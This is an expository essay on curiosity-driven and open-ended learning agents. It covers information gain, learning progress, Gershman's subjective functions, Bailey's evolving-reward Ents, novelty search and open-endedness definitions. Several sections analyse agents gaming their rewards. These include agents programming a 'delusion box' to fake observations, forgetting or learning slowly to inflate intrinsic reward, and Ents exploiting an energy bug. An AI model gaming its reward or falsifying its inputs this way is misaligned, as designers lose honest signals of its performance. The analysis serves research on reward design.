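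An agent that seeks surprise behaves very differently. *AIXIjs* describes one whose utility for an observation is −ln of the probability the agent had assigned to that observation. This agent gets 0.69 nats from every flip of the fair coin. It gets 5.5 nats each time it looks at a single pixel that takes one of 256 shades of grey at random, about eight times as much as it gets from finding out what the switch does. In a deterministic world the agent explores well, because anything it can't predict is something it doesn't yet know. If the world contains a rich enough source of noise, the agent gets stuck watching it.

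Surprise can be a misleading reward even without noise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which an agent has two actions in a world that may end. One action has a 10% chance of producing a signal that identifies which of two worlds the agent is in. The other has a 50% chance of producing a signal that is the same in both. If the agent computes surprise from these raw probabilities, the useless action scores 0.5 bits and the useful one 0.43. Rescaling the probabilities of the signals so that they add up to 1 fixes this, giving the useful action 1 bit and the useless one zero.

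A coin of unknown bias lies between the decisive test and pure noise. If the robot considers every bias equally likely, the first flip gives it about 0.19 nats of information about the bias, on average. After a hundred flips, the next one gives about 0.005. Similarly, the robot has to watch a noisy television for a while to find out that it is noise, but its reward for watching shrinks as it learns this.

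When an observer scores what a learner has already done by the drop in entropy, good learning can count as a loss. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of something false and new evidence brings it down to 50%. This is surely good learning, but the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, so the gain is −0.37. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities moved, gives +0.51. The two measures have the same average over the observations that the robot expects, so they lead it to choose the same experiments, but they can rank two actual histories differently by how much learning each contained.

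### What the ideal agent learns

The main result by Orseau and colleagues is that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. This result holds for any countable list of hypotheses and any prior probabilities over them, provided the true environment is on the list with a prior probability above zero.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when the list of hypotheses is finite. The agent then starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and the total information it expects to gain can't exceed that amount. So the gain it can expect from any course of action shrinks towards zero over time. If two hypotheses it still took seriously disagreed about an untried action, the agent could expect to learn something by trying it. In the long run, therefore, the remaining hypotheses must agree about untried actions too.

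An ordinary Bayesian agent that maximises reward has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter note that such an agent learns the value of its own policy but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently. A cleaning robot that never opens a certain door may estimate its own rewards perfectly without learning what is behind the door.

An agent can predict accurately without identifying the true hypothesis. *AIXIjs* gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Nothing the agent sees before Tuesday can rule this out, and there is always a version with a later date.

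Nobody can build the ideal agent. Leike and Hutter prove that when the list contains every computable environment, a nearly optimal version with a finite lifetime is "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually get it right, but nobody can tell when it has. Practical systems therefore use measures that are easier to compute, such as falling error.

### Agents that can falsify their own inputs

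The cleaning robot from the first example could close its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Ring and Orseau (2011) study this problem in general in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They give each of four agents a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it likes, and ask which agents would use it.

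The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will switch to the box once it is more than two-thirds confident that the box exists. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations will fake them if that is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

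Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent, unlike the others, will not use the box consistently. It gains by ruling out hypotheses, and a signal it wrote itself rules out very few. It may learn something from finding out how the box works, but after that it has more to learn from the rest of the world, which the box hides.

They argue this informally rather than prove it, and the argument strictly applies only to an agent that already knows its true environment and expects to gain by eliminating the alternatives. Their agent also seeks surprise, and it operates in deterministic environments. The 2013 agent should avoid the box for much the same reason, since all its hypotheses make the same predictions about a signal whose source it controls and understands.

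*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours another way to keep an agent from fooling itself, which is to define its utility function over its learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that wanted clean floors according to its model would have no reason to fake what it sees, because its model would still contain the dirt. However, the model must be accurate. The post gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. Unlike the knowledge-seeker, this agent also needs somebody to specify what it should want.

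### Forgetting in order to relearn

If learning earns a reward, an agent might get more reward by forgetting things and learning them again. The robot could let its error on the new toy rise from 0.4 back to 0.6, then bring it down again and get another 0.2 of reward.

The robot can't gain reward by forgetting and relearning if it also counts its losses. Learning, forgetting and relearning then earn 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2, the same 0.2 as learning once. With discounting, the cycle lowers the total reward, because the loss comes before the matching gain. The robot benefits from the cycle only if the designer ignores negative progress, in which case ten rounds of relearning earn 2.0. A designer might do this to avoid punishing the robot for returning to a toy it has half forgotten.

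RetroAgent ignores negative progress but avoids the problem because its record of past success never falls. Once the agent has averaged 60% on a task, it must beat 60% to earn more intrinsic reward, even if its success has since dropped to 20%. It therefore earns no intrinsic reward for recovering a skill it lost by accident, and only the ordinary task reward encourages it to do so.

The ideal knowledge-seeker cannot do this because it remembers its whole history and always updates by Bayes' theorem. An agent could also try to learn slowly so that its errors last longer. Gershman, whose own proposal uses expected prediction error, argues that learning slowly would reduce the reward the agent achieves.

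### Dependence on the learner's own model

*AIXIjs* describes knowledge as an objective quantity, up to the choice of hypotheses and prior probabilities, but that choice can make a large difference. Suppose two robots face the same switch. One thinks it is equally likely to light either of two lamps, while the other is already 99% sure, correctly, that it lights the green one. Flipping the switch has an expected information gain of 0.69 nats for the first robot and 0.06 for the second, so ranking them by information gained would put the more ignorant robot ahead.

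Learning progress has the same defect. A robot that has mastered the toy earns no reward from it, while a beginner earns 0.2. Both measures are much more useful for choosing what one learner should do next than for judging which of two learners is better. An evaluator could compare two learners by giving them the same hypotheses and prior, or by testing them on the same predictions afterwards, but either way the standard would be chosen from outside.

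What counts as noise also depends on the learner's limits. A robot whose model can't represent a code will treat an encrypted message as noise, while a robot with a richer model might make steady progress on it. The period over which a robot measures progress matters too. If its error on a hard skill falls by 0.001 a day, a robot that compares this minute with the last will detect no progress. It can't distinguish a skill that takes months to learn from one that is unlearnable, so it will give up, possibly just before a breakthrough.

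Bad priors are less of a problem for a knowledge-seeker than for an agent that seeks reward. *AIXIjs* reports a theorem by Leike and Hutter on "dogmatic" priors, which can make a Bayesian reward-seeker stick to almost any policy as long as that policy yields reasonably high reward. The agent is convinced that anything else would be worse, so it never checks. A knowledge-seeker with the same prior would eventually run out of things to learn from its usual routine, and then even a small chance of learning something elsewhere would be worth taking. But it can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that its prior left out, so Demski's objection to Bayesian learners applies here too.

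### Indifference to what is learned

Rewarding an agent for information gain takes no account of how useful the information is, and some information will never help the agent gain any other reward. If the odds were even, finding out which of two pebbles is heavier is worth 0.69 nats, the same as finding out which of two drugs cures a disease. Rewarding learning progress has the same problem, since a drop in error of 0.2 earns 0.2 whether the robot is learning to stack blocks or to tear up the carpet.

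One reply is that it is better to learn broadly, because nobody knows in advance which knowledge will be useful. This is somewhat persuasive for an agent with unlimited time, but any real agent has to leave most questions unanswered, and there are practically endless questions about pebbles.

Another reply is to use curiosity only as a means to reward. An agent called BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter discuss, normally does whatever it expects to earn the most reward. When the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, it explores for a while, and the threshold falls gradually towards zero. Under certain conditions on how it discounts the future, its performance approaches the best possible on average over time, and the share of steps it spends exploring approaches zero. This is an attractive compromise for an agent with a known goal, but it requires the extrinsic reward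 that curiosity was supposed to replace.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefentette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, restrict the subject matter instead. They want agents to keep seeking challenges at the edge of their abilities, where they have the most room to improve, but they judge the results on tasks that people perform, would perform or would benefit from. One system is more general than another if it performs acceptably on more of these tasks and does at least as well as the other on every task where the other performs acceptably. This definition would allow some comparisons that can't be made using learning progress, although two systems with different strengths would often be unranked. Someone would also have to decide which tasks people would benefit from and what performance is acceptable.

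### Harmful experiments

Suppose the cleaning robot isn't sure which of two fluids dissolves the varnish on the office floor. It could ask the owner or pour both on the floor. If the two methods are equally reliable, both give the robot the same 0.69 nats of information, and a pure knowledge-seeker has no reason to prefer asking.

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids inescapable traps because it couldn't learn much more once stuck in one. This protects the agent's future supply of information, but it doesn't protect the floor or the owner. Ring and Orseau similarly find that their knowledge-seeker becomes more timid once the environment can rewrite the agent's program, but an agent that protects its own survival can still take risks with everything else.

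Even the protection against traps has limits. Suppose a lever might be harmless or might permanently disable the robot. Early on, the robot will leave the lever alone because it has a lot of future information to lose. Once it has learned nearly everything else, it has little left to lose, and pulling the lever may be the best remaining experiment. The guarantee that the robot will learn about untried actions comes partly from its willingness to try them eventually.

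Agents that explore thoroughly for the sake of reward face a similar problem. According to a reader's comment on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the paper shows that any agent guaranteed to find the best policy in environments without traps will end up trapped in environments that have them. *AIXIjs* likewise warns that an agent can achieve this kind of optimality in uncertain environments only by exploring so boldly that it eventually falls into a trap.

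The designer could forbid certain experiments or require a person's approval, but somebody has to judge which experiments to forbid, because information gain can't identify them. The robot could also experiment in a simulator, where it can't damage a real floor. Jiang and colleagues note that cost and danger are the usual reasons for training reinforcement-learning agents in simulation, but that a fixed simulator offers only the experiences its designers built into it. If the designers left out how the fluids affect varnish, the robot can learn this only by testing them on a real floor.

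## Agents that choose their own goals: Gershman's subjective functions

A robot driven only by curiosity has no reason to prefer one subject to another. In December 2025 Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, proposed an agent that sets itself a specific goal, pursues it in the ordinary way and then picks another.

The agent makes decisions at two levels. The upper level picks a goal, such as being in the kitchen. The lower level then faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. If the upper level later picks the bathroom, the reward function changes, but the floor plan and the agent's possible movements stay the same.

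The upper level needs a measure to choose between goals, which Gershman calls a subjective function because it depends on the agent's internal state. An ordinary objective function scores every robot by the same outside rule, but a subjective function may give the kitchen a high score for one robot and zero for another in the same spot because they have different expectations.

People also seem to separate choosing a goal from pursuing it. Gershman cites experiments in which 4- and 5-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and some so high that the children had to jump for them. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump. Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals with less predictable outcomes, which teach them more about their own abilities. The results also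 fit a simpler explanation, that children enjoy jumping.

### Five criteria for a good measure

Gershman says that in a narrow technical sense any subjective function is as good as any other, but he gives five intuitive criteria for preferring some of them:

- Coverage: the agent should pursue a broad range of goals and not cycle among a few.
- Efficiency: it should favour goals it can achieve from its present state, and move on quickly after achieving one.
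- Compatibility: the measure should reuse calculations that the agent already makes while pursuing goals.
- Resistance to self-deception: the agent should not be able to score well by deciding that every state is blissful.
- Robustness: the measure should not depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the state.

The designer sets these criteria. A robot that repeated one goal forever would fail the first criterion, but it might have no reason of its own to see this as a failure. Gershman wants coverage because researchers associate it with general intelligence, so the criteria reflect a view of good learning that was in place before the agent chose any goals.

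### Expected prediction error

Value fails the first criterion. An agent that chose goals by value would keep picking the nearest one it could reach, because discounting favours rewards that come soon. Gershman wants goals to become less attractive as the agent masters them. He achieves this by taking the usual discounted sum and replacing the rewards with prediction errors:

expected prediction error = expected sum, over all future steps *t*, of γ^t × prediction error at step *t*

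Most of this sum cancels out. Suppose the robot is one step from the kitchen, arriving ends the attempt, and γ is 0.8. The reward of 1 is one step away, so the true value of the robot's position is 0.8, but the robot's estimate is only 0.5. If its estimate for the kitchen itself is 0.9, the two prediction errors are

before the step: 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.22

on arrival: 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.10

The discounted total is 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.30. The estimate for the kitchen made no difference, since it added 0.72 to the first error and took 0.72 off the discounted second one. On a longer route, every intermediate estimate cancels in the same way. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it leaves

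expected prediction error = true value − estimated value,

which here is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The estimates must stay still, or nearly still, while the agent adds up its errors, because otherwise the terms would not match.

After enough visits the estimate reaches 0.8 and the expected prediction error is zero, so the robot no longer has a reason to choose the kitchen. An impossible goal also scores zero if the robot correctly estimates its value as zero. The measure therefore favours goals that the robot has neither mastered nor found to be impossible, much as learning progress does.

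Unlike learning progress, Gershman's measure counts pleasant surprises as gains and disappointments as losses. He argues that an agent that sought both kinds of error could spend a lot of time in unpleasant states. But suppose the robot's estimate for the kitchen is 0.9 and the true value is 0.8. The expected prediction error is −0.1, so the robot has a reason to avoid the kitchen and keep its overestimate. Gershman thinks this makes the theory more realistic as psychology, because people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. This is a defect in a standard for learning, because an agent that finds out it was too optimistic has learned something.

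It is also unclear how the robot could know about the gap between the true value, 0.8, and its estimate, 0.5. If it knew the true value, it should raise its estimate immediately, just as a logical inductor should move a price that it expects to change. Perhaps 0.5 describes the robot's present skill and 0.8 what it could achieve with practice. The upper level would then have to forecast the robot's own improvement, as the MAGELLAN agent learned to do.

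Gershman says that the upper level must anticipate which goals will bring positive errors, but he describes the framework as not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. He also leaves open which settings would give good coverage and whether the approach would scale to vast numbers of goals. He reports no trained agent, so his claim that the measure leads to open-ended learning is an untested prediction from the formula.

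Even if the agent worked as intended, its measure would share two weaknesses with learning progress. It would compare learners poorly, since two robots that reach the kitchen equally well would score 0.3 and 0 if only the first underestimated its ability. It also doesn't account for whether a goal is worthwhile. Gershman's examples of goals people set themselves include a world record for visiting 46,495 pubs.

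### Keeping some attachment to value

When all the robot's estimates are accurate, every goal has an expected prediction error of zero, so the robot has no reason to choose a better goal over a worse one. Gershman therefore proposes a mixture, with a weight α (alpha) between 0 and 1:

score = α × true value + (1 − α) × expected prediction error

This simplifies to true value − (1 − α) × estimated value. With α at 0.2, the kitchen scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40 while the robot's estimate is 0.5. Once the estimate is accurate, the kitchen scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A mastered goal keeps a fifth of its value, so the robot has a reason to return to its best goals when nothing surprises it any more.

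### Fooling itself

An agent that chooses its own rewards might choose one that gives 1 at every step forever. With a γ of 0.8, this is worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. Gershman replies that the agent would come to expect this reward, so its expected prediction error would fall to zero. This is true of the unmixed measure, but with α at 0.2, the reward still scores 0.2 × 5 = 1.00 after the agent has got used to it, well above the 0.40 for the kitchen. Gershman hints at this in a footnote, suggesting that people may differ in α and therefore in how prone they are to self-deception.

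The agent could also keep its expectations low by learning slowly. If the robot's estimate stayed at 0.5, the expected prediction error in the kitchen would remain 0.3 no matter how many times the robot had been there.

Gershman's reply, that slow learning lowers the value the agent obtains, works only if the loss is large enough. Suppose slow learning lowers the true value from 0.8 to 0.7 and keeps the estimate at 0.5. The robot then scores 0.2 on the unmixed measure, whereas an honest robot that has mastered the kitchen scores zero. With α at 0.2, the slow learner scores 0.30 and the honest one 0.16. Self-deception would stop being an advantage only if the true value fell below 0.5 on the unmixed measure, or below 0.56 with α at 0.2. A low estimate brings no benefit only when α is 1, and the measure is then just value.

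Low estimates may not reduce value at all. If the robot picks its moves by comparing estimates, and they are all too low by the same amount, their order is correct and the robot can still take the best route. But it will choose worse routes if slow learning leaves the estimates in the wrong order.

Gershman's reply therefore holds when the same learning process improves both the estimates and the behaviour, and when interfering with that process reduces value enough. The designer can also prevent deliberate cheating by giving the agent no control over its estimates. In Gershman's set-up, the upper level chooses only goals, and temporal-difference learning updates the estimates.

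An estimate can still stay too low by accident. Gershman discusses an experiment in which pigeons could choose between food that always came and food that came half the time, with a coloured light announcing the result in advance. The pigeons preferred the second option, although it gave them half as much food. He suggests that the delay between light and food may keep the birds' estimates too low, so the option keeps turning out better than they expect. If he is right, an agent can follow his measure and settle on a much worse option without trying to deceive itself.

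### Bailey's evolving rewards

Researchers have trained other agents whose rewards change as they learn. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated an ecosystem of creatures called Ents, which eat plants, pick up objects, reproduce and die. An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven components: eating, reproduction, pain and four kinds of things it can give to other Ents. Coins, one of these four kinds, are useless and take time and energy to collect. Bailey initially set the weights at 1 for reproduction, 0.3 for eating, 0.3 for each coin and −1 for pain.

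Each Ent inherits its mother's weights and a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When it gives birth, it compares the reward it has received with what it expected. If it has received more from coins than expected, its offspring inherits a higher weight and a higher expectation for coins, and if it has received less, both go down. Only the weight for pain never changes.

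Like Gershman's measure, this algorithm uses the gap between received and expected reward, but with the opposite effect. In Gershman's scheme, an activity loses its appeal once the agent has learned to expect the reward, while in Bailey's, doing better than expected makes the activity more attractive to the next generation. Some families of Ents came to value coins more and more, but when coins were plentiful, the keenest collectors tended to have fewer offspring, so their taste for coins died out.

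Bailey began by dropping 10 coins into the environment every 10 seconds, then increased the supply steadily. After 10,000 seconds it reached 107 coins in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. He varied whether the Ents' shared policy kept learning, whether their bodies evolved and whether their reward weights changed, and recorded how many populations survived:

| What could change | Survived slower increase | Survived faster increase |
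|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, reward weights and bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed weights made the populations last more than 50% longer on average, but they still spent so much time on coins that they died out. When the weights could change but bodies could not, the average weight for coins in the surviving populations fell from 0.3 to 0.04 or less, and the Ents left many coins on the ground. The last row is harder to explain, but Bailey suggests that under the faster increase, harmful variations in the Ents' bodies destroyed the population before the rewards could adapt.

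He then made coins give an Ent energy and a better chance of reproducing. All 12 populations survived, and the weight for coins rose to its maximum of 1. When coins were mildly poisonous, 9 of 12 populations survived, and the weight fell almost to zero. None of 12 populations survived a stronger poison. Bailey blames the faster increase in supply, but he tested the stronger poison with the faster increase and the weaker one with the slower, so the poison's strength may also have mattered.

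In a final test, the Ents had never seen coins and started with a weight near zero for them. The weight stayed there when coins were useless and rose to 1 when they were beneficial. This is decent evidence that changing rewards can help learners adapt to conditions their designer didn't plan for. However, the fixed reward that failed was one Bailey had deliberately made unsuitable, and he leaves a comparison with curiosity-based rewards to future work.

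The Ents' rewards can change, but Bailey chose their seven components and the rule for updating them, and the algorithm can't add a component if something new turns out to matter. Success means that the population survives, which depends on the simulated physics. During early development, a sign error in the calculation of energy used for movement let the Ents gain energy without eating. They quickly learned to race backwards in tight circles, which counted as learning well by the standard of survival.

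Agents can also survive while doing a lot that is pointless. In one example with evolving bodies and the slower increase, the Ents became smaller, shorter-lived and very numerous. By the end they were collecting coins about as fast as Bailey supplied them, because they could now do so without dying out.

### Rewriting a changing reward as a fixed one

Any scheme like these can be rewritten as a single fixed reward by treating whatever changes as part of the state. For the Ents, the state then includes the current weights, and the same formula always gives the reward: weight for eating × food eaten + weight for coins × coins gained, and so on for the other components. For Gershman's robot, the enlarged state includes its goal and its estimates. One fixed table can then give a reward of 1 for being in the kitchen when the goal is the kitchen, and likewise for every other goal. The upper level's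 measure is also a fixed function of the enlarged state.

Gershman accepts this, but he keeps his two levels separate, partly because merging them would make the calculation harder. With 100 places, any of which could be the goal, the merged problem has 10,000 combinations of place and goal, even before counting the estimates. If the upper level fixes the goal first, the lower level considers only 100 places. But the agent may then persist with a bad goal, as people often do.

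The objection can go further, since any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this argument, which it attributes to the AI researcher Rohin Shah and others before him, with a creature that only twitches. If a history has a utility of 1 when the creature makes exactly the twitches it would in fact make, and 0 otherwise, the creature maximises utility perfectly. The same is true of the robot's worn gearbox if the utility is 1 when the gears wear down exactly as they do.

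Saying that an agent maximises a fixed reward is therefore informative only if we limit which rewards are allowed. *A simple toy coherence theorem* points out that any policy is optimal for some reward if we can freely choose the rewards at every step, but that this changes when only the final state counts. Suppose two robots can each go to the kitchen or the bathroom. The robot in the hall goes to the kitchen, and the robot in the office goes to the bathroom. Rewards for particular moves can explain both choices. But if both robots care only about the room they end up in, and rank the rooms in the same way, their choices make sense only if they value the two rooms equally.

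Nobody can write the twitching creature's utility function without already knowing what the creature will do, so the function is useless for training or judging it. But a designer could use Gershman's formula to write the agent's flattened reward in advance. This second rewriting is a more serious objection because it shows that the designer has fixed a standard after all.

An agent trained on a flattened reward might still behave differently from a two-level agent, whose lower level takes the current goal as given and has no reason to change it to an easier one. If an Ent treated its weights as part of the world and maximised total reward over the long run, it could benefit from raising those weights. Bailey looked for this kind of reward hacking under stable conditions and found no systematic rise in the weights.

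Conjecture's *AGI will have learnt utility functions* suggests a more useful meaning of "fixed", describing an agent with a fixed utility function as one that receives no feedback that could change the function. By this definition, the lower level of Gershman's agent has no fixed reward, because its goals change with what the agent has learned. The upper level has a fixed standard, because nothing the agent experiences can change α or replace expected prediction error with another measure. In Bailey's simulations, experience can change six of the weights, but not the weight for pain or the updating rule.

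An agent with no fixed reward can therefore still have a fixed rule for how experience changes its goals. A designer could add a third level to revise that rule, but that level would need its own measure.

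## Definitions of open-ended learning: novelty to an observer, and useful information

Any rule for choosing goals needs a measure, but that measure could favour whatever is new without mentioning goals or success. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tried this on simulated robots in a maze, and later researchers built novelty into formal definitions of open-ended learning.

### Rewarding difference in a maze

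Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, scores each one and fills the next generation with altered copies of the high scorers. Each candidate was a small neural network that steered a robot using distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the exit.

The obvious score, how close to the exit the robot stops, can reward a robot for getting stuck, because the mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit. A change that takes the robot back out towards the real route lowers its score, so the change doesn't survive selection. Lehman and Stanley call this deception and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together.

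Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit. The algorithm records where each robot stopped and compares that place with the stopping places of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time:

novelty = average distance to the *k* nearest stopping places

If *k* is 3 and the nearest three robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away, the novelty is 2. A robot alone in a corridor, with its nearest neighbours 10, 11 and 12 units away, gets 11 and is much more likely to have offspring. (The experiment used squared distances, but the principle is the same.)

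Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on a medium maze and a hard one, with a third method that picked parents at random:

| What the algorithm rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping near the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Stopping somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while searching by the distance score needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, searching by the distance score did no better than chance.

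Rewarding difference worked because once enough robots have stopped in a dead end, another that stops there gets almost no reward. A robot that gets a little way along the real route gets a large reward, even if it ends up further from the exit. The outer walls limit the number of places to stop, so a population that keeps finding new ones will probably reach the exit eventually.

Novelty search depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley opened up the hard maze so that robots could leave it, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the distance score solved it in 2 of 100. A robot could keep earning novelty indefinitely by wandering across the empty space outside in slightly different directions, which taught it nothing about mazes.

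Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. In one variant, the algorithm described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so two robots on opposite sides of the exit could look identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It did much better with a coarse grid of 16 squares, which kept distant places distinct, though it needed about three times as many trials as with exact positions. Choosing a suitable description requires some knowledge of the problem.

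These results are good evidence that a goal can be a bad guide for a search. They are weaker evidence that learning can do without a goal, since Lehman and Stanley stopped each run when a robot reached the exit and counted that as success. They still used the goal to judge learning, even though novelty had replaced it as the reward.

### Surprising but learnable

Novelty search would give a high score to robots that scattered over an empty plain. A definition of open-ended learning has to rule out at least some of this pointless variety. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) does so by requiring that the novelty also be learnable.

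Their definition has a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what will come later. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's loss when it has seen the artifacts up to time *t* and predicts the one at a later time *T*, and E for the expected value. The system is novel if

∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T′* > *T*: E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

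In words, if the observer stops watching at any point, then for every future artifact there is a still later one that it would find harder to predict. The system is learnable if

∀*T*, ∀*t* < *t′* < *T*: E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A system is learnable to an observer if watching it for longer always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. It is open-ended for that observer if it is also novel.

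Suppose a system designs one machine a day and adds one new principle each time, so that the machine on day 6 uses six principles. An observer learns each principle on the day it appears, and its loss is the number of principles in a machine that it doesn't yet know. Compare this with static whose statistics the observer already knows, and with a finished game-player, a program that has stopped training and plays the same way every day. With made-up losses for the last two:

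| System | Seen 2 days, predicting day 5 | Seen 2 days, predicting day 6 | Seen 3 days, predicting day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finished game-player | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Growing designer | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Novelty requires the observer's loss to rise eventually as it predicts further ahead, which happens only with the growing designer. Learnability requires the loss to fall once the observer has seen another day. The game-player passes the learnability test while the observer is still working out its style, but it fails the novelty test because its behavior never becomes harder to predict. Static fails both tests.

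Hughes and colleagues point out that a noisy television isn't learnable if someone keeps switching it to an arbitrary new channel, because the earlier channels don't help an observer predict the next one.

An observer who keeps up with the growing designer always has a loss of 1 for the next day's machine, so each new machine surprises it, but the surprise doesn't grow over time.

### A running total of coin flips

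The definition excludes noise, but it admits a running total of coin flips, which is almost as empty. Suppose a system flips a fair coin every day, adds 1 for heads, subtracts 1 for tails, and announces the total. The best prediction of any future total is today's total, and the expected squared error is the number of flips between now and then. An observer who has seen two days therefore has an expected loss of 3 for day 5 and 4 for day 6. After a third day, its expected loss for day 6 falls to 3. These losses are the same as the growing designer's, so the running total is also open-ended.

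A worn gearbox, which Gershman's definition of learning was meant to exclude, also meets both conditions until its gears fall apart. If its looseness grows each day by an amount that can't be predicted exactly, its condition next year is harder to predict than its condition next week, and measuring it tomorrow will improve both predictions.

Hughes and colleagues could reply that the observer has chosen a poor loss, since in their definition what is interesting depends on that choice. Their example is a research student who studies a rival laboratory's papers and cares about the methods but not the font. An observer with no interest in looseness would score its predictions on something else, and the gearbox would no longer qualify. This is a fair reply, but it means that novelty and learnability can identify worthwhile learning only if the observer already has a view of what is worth predicting.

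The definition also sets no minimum rate at which novelty must grow. Losses of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on satisfy it because each is higher than the last, even though the later artifacts are almost equally surprising. And because it only classifies systems as open-ended or not, it can't be used to judge which of two open-ended systems is learning better.

### The choice of observer

Hughes and colleagues' paper uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as its leading example of an open-ended system. The artifacts are the successive strategies AlphaGo learned by playing against itself. Its moves surprised expert players, who could improve by studying them, yet later versions could still beat these players.

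Whether AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go, and who tracked how often each version of AlphaZero won against it, would never find a new version surprising. An average player would be surprised early on, but would eventually find the program's play too strange to learn from. The program is open-ended for an expert, whose knowledge lies between theirs.

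Learnability also depends on the observer's memory. A person reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles may keep finding new ideas that build on old ones. But once they start forgetting the definition of a derivative, having read more no longer helps them with the chain rule, and learnability fails even though the articles haven't changed.

Hughes and colleagues don't consider this problem fatal, because once someone specifies the observer, experiments can test whether a system is open-ended, for instance by measuring how well people predict its output. They treat humans as the most important observers, particularly for safety. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means approximating Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones. Even if they are right, agreement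 wouldn't show that the learning was worthwhile, since an ideal predictor's forecasts of a running total of coin flips would also get less accurate the further ahead they went.

The observer's loss must be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, as Hughes and colleagues point out, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent some that it found novel and learnable, and declare the system open-ended. But if people discover that they have been tracking the wrong features of a system, they have to choose a new loss, and the definition includes no rule for when to do so or which one to choose.

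### A system that observes itself

The observer may be part of the system. AlphaGo, for example, played against its own strategies and learned from results it had not predicted. Hughes and colleagues call such an internal observer a proxy observer if the system uses the observer's judgements to improve. They want a proxy observer to guide the system towards things that people outside it will find novel and learnable, and suggest that language models could do this because they have learned much about what people find interesting.

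A system that acts as its own observer could cheat, because it grades itself. The definition rules out one way of doing this. A system that forgot its discoveries so that they would surprise it again would fail the learnability condition, because a longer history would no longer improve its predictions. But a system could still flip coins and keep a running total, and it would always find its own output novel and learnable. It would take an outside observer with a different loss to recognize that the system was doing nothing useful.

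### Gaps that novelty leaves

A system that impresses an expert may still leave large parts of its subject unexplored. Researchers looking for weaknesses in reimplementations of AlphaZero found strategies that beat them, including some simple enough for amateurs to learn. As Hughes and colleagues concede, "Novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage." A Go program can therefore play at a superhuman level throughout its training and still lose to a strategy it never encountered.

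They have a similar worry about wider subjects, such as all of mathematics or all proteins, where an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless molecules. They want people to be able to steer such systems, but they say that doing this without losing the open-endedness is an unsolved problem.

Many systems also stop being novel after a while. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, showed new abilities for about a month of training before its novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended. They do not consider models trained once on a fixed dataset open-ended at all, at least for an observer who can learn the patterns in that dataset. They accept that regular retraining and new material in the model's prompt complicate this argument.

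### New goals without better performance

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) give an earlier, less demanding definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will still produce something the observer considers new. They apply this definition mainly to agents whose goals come from such a process.

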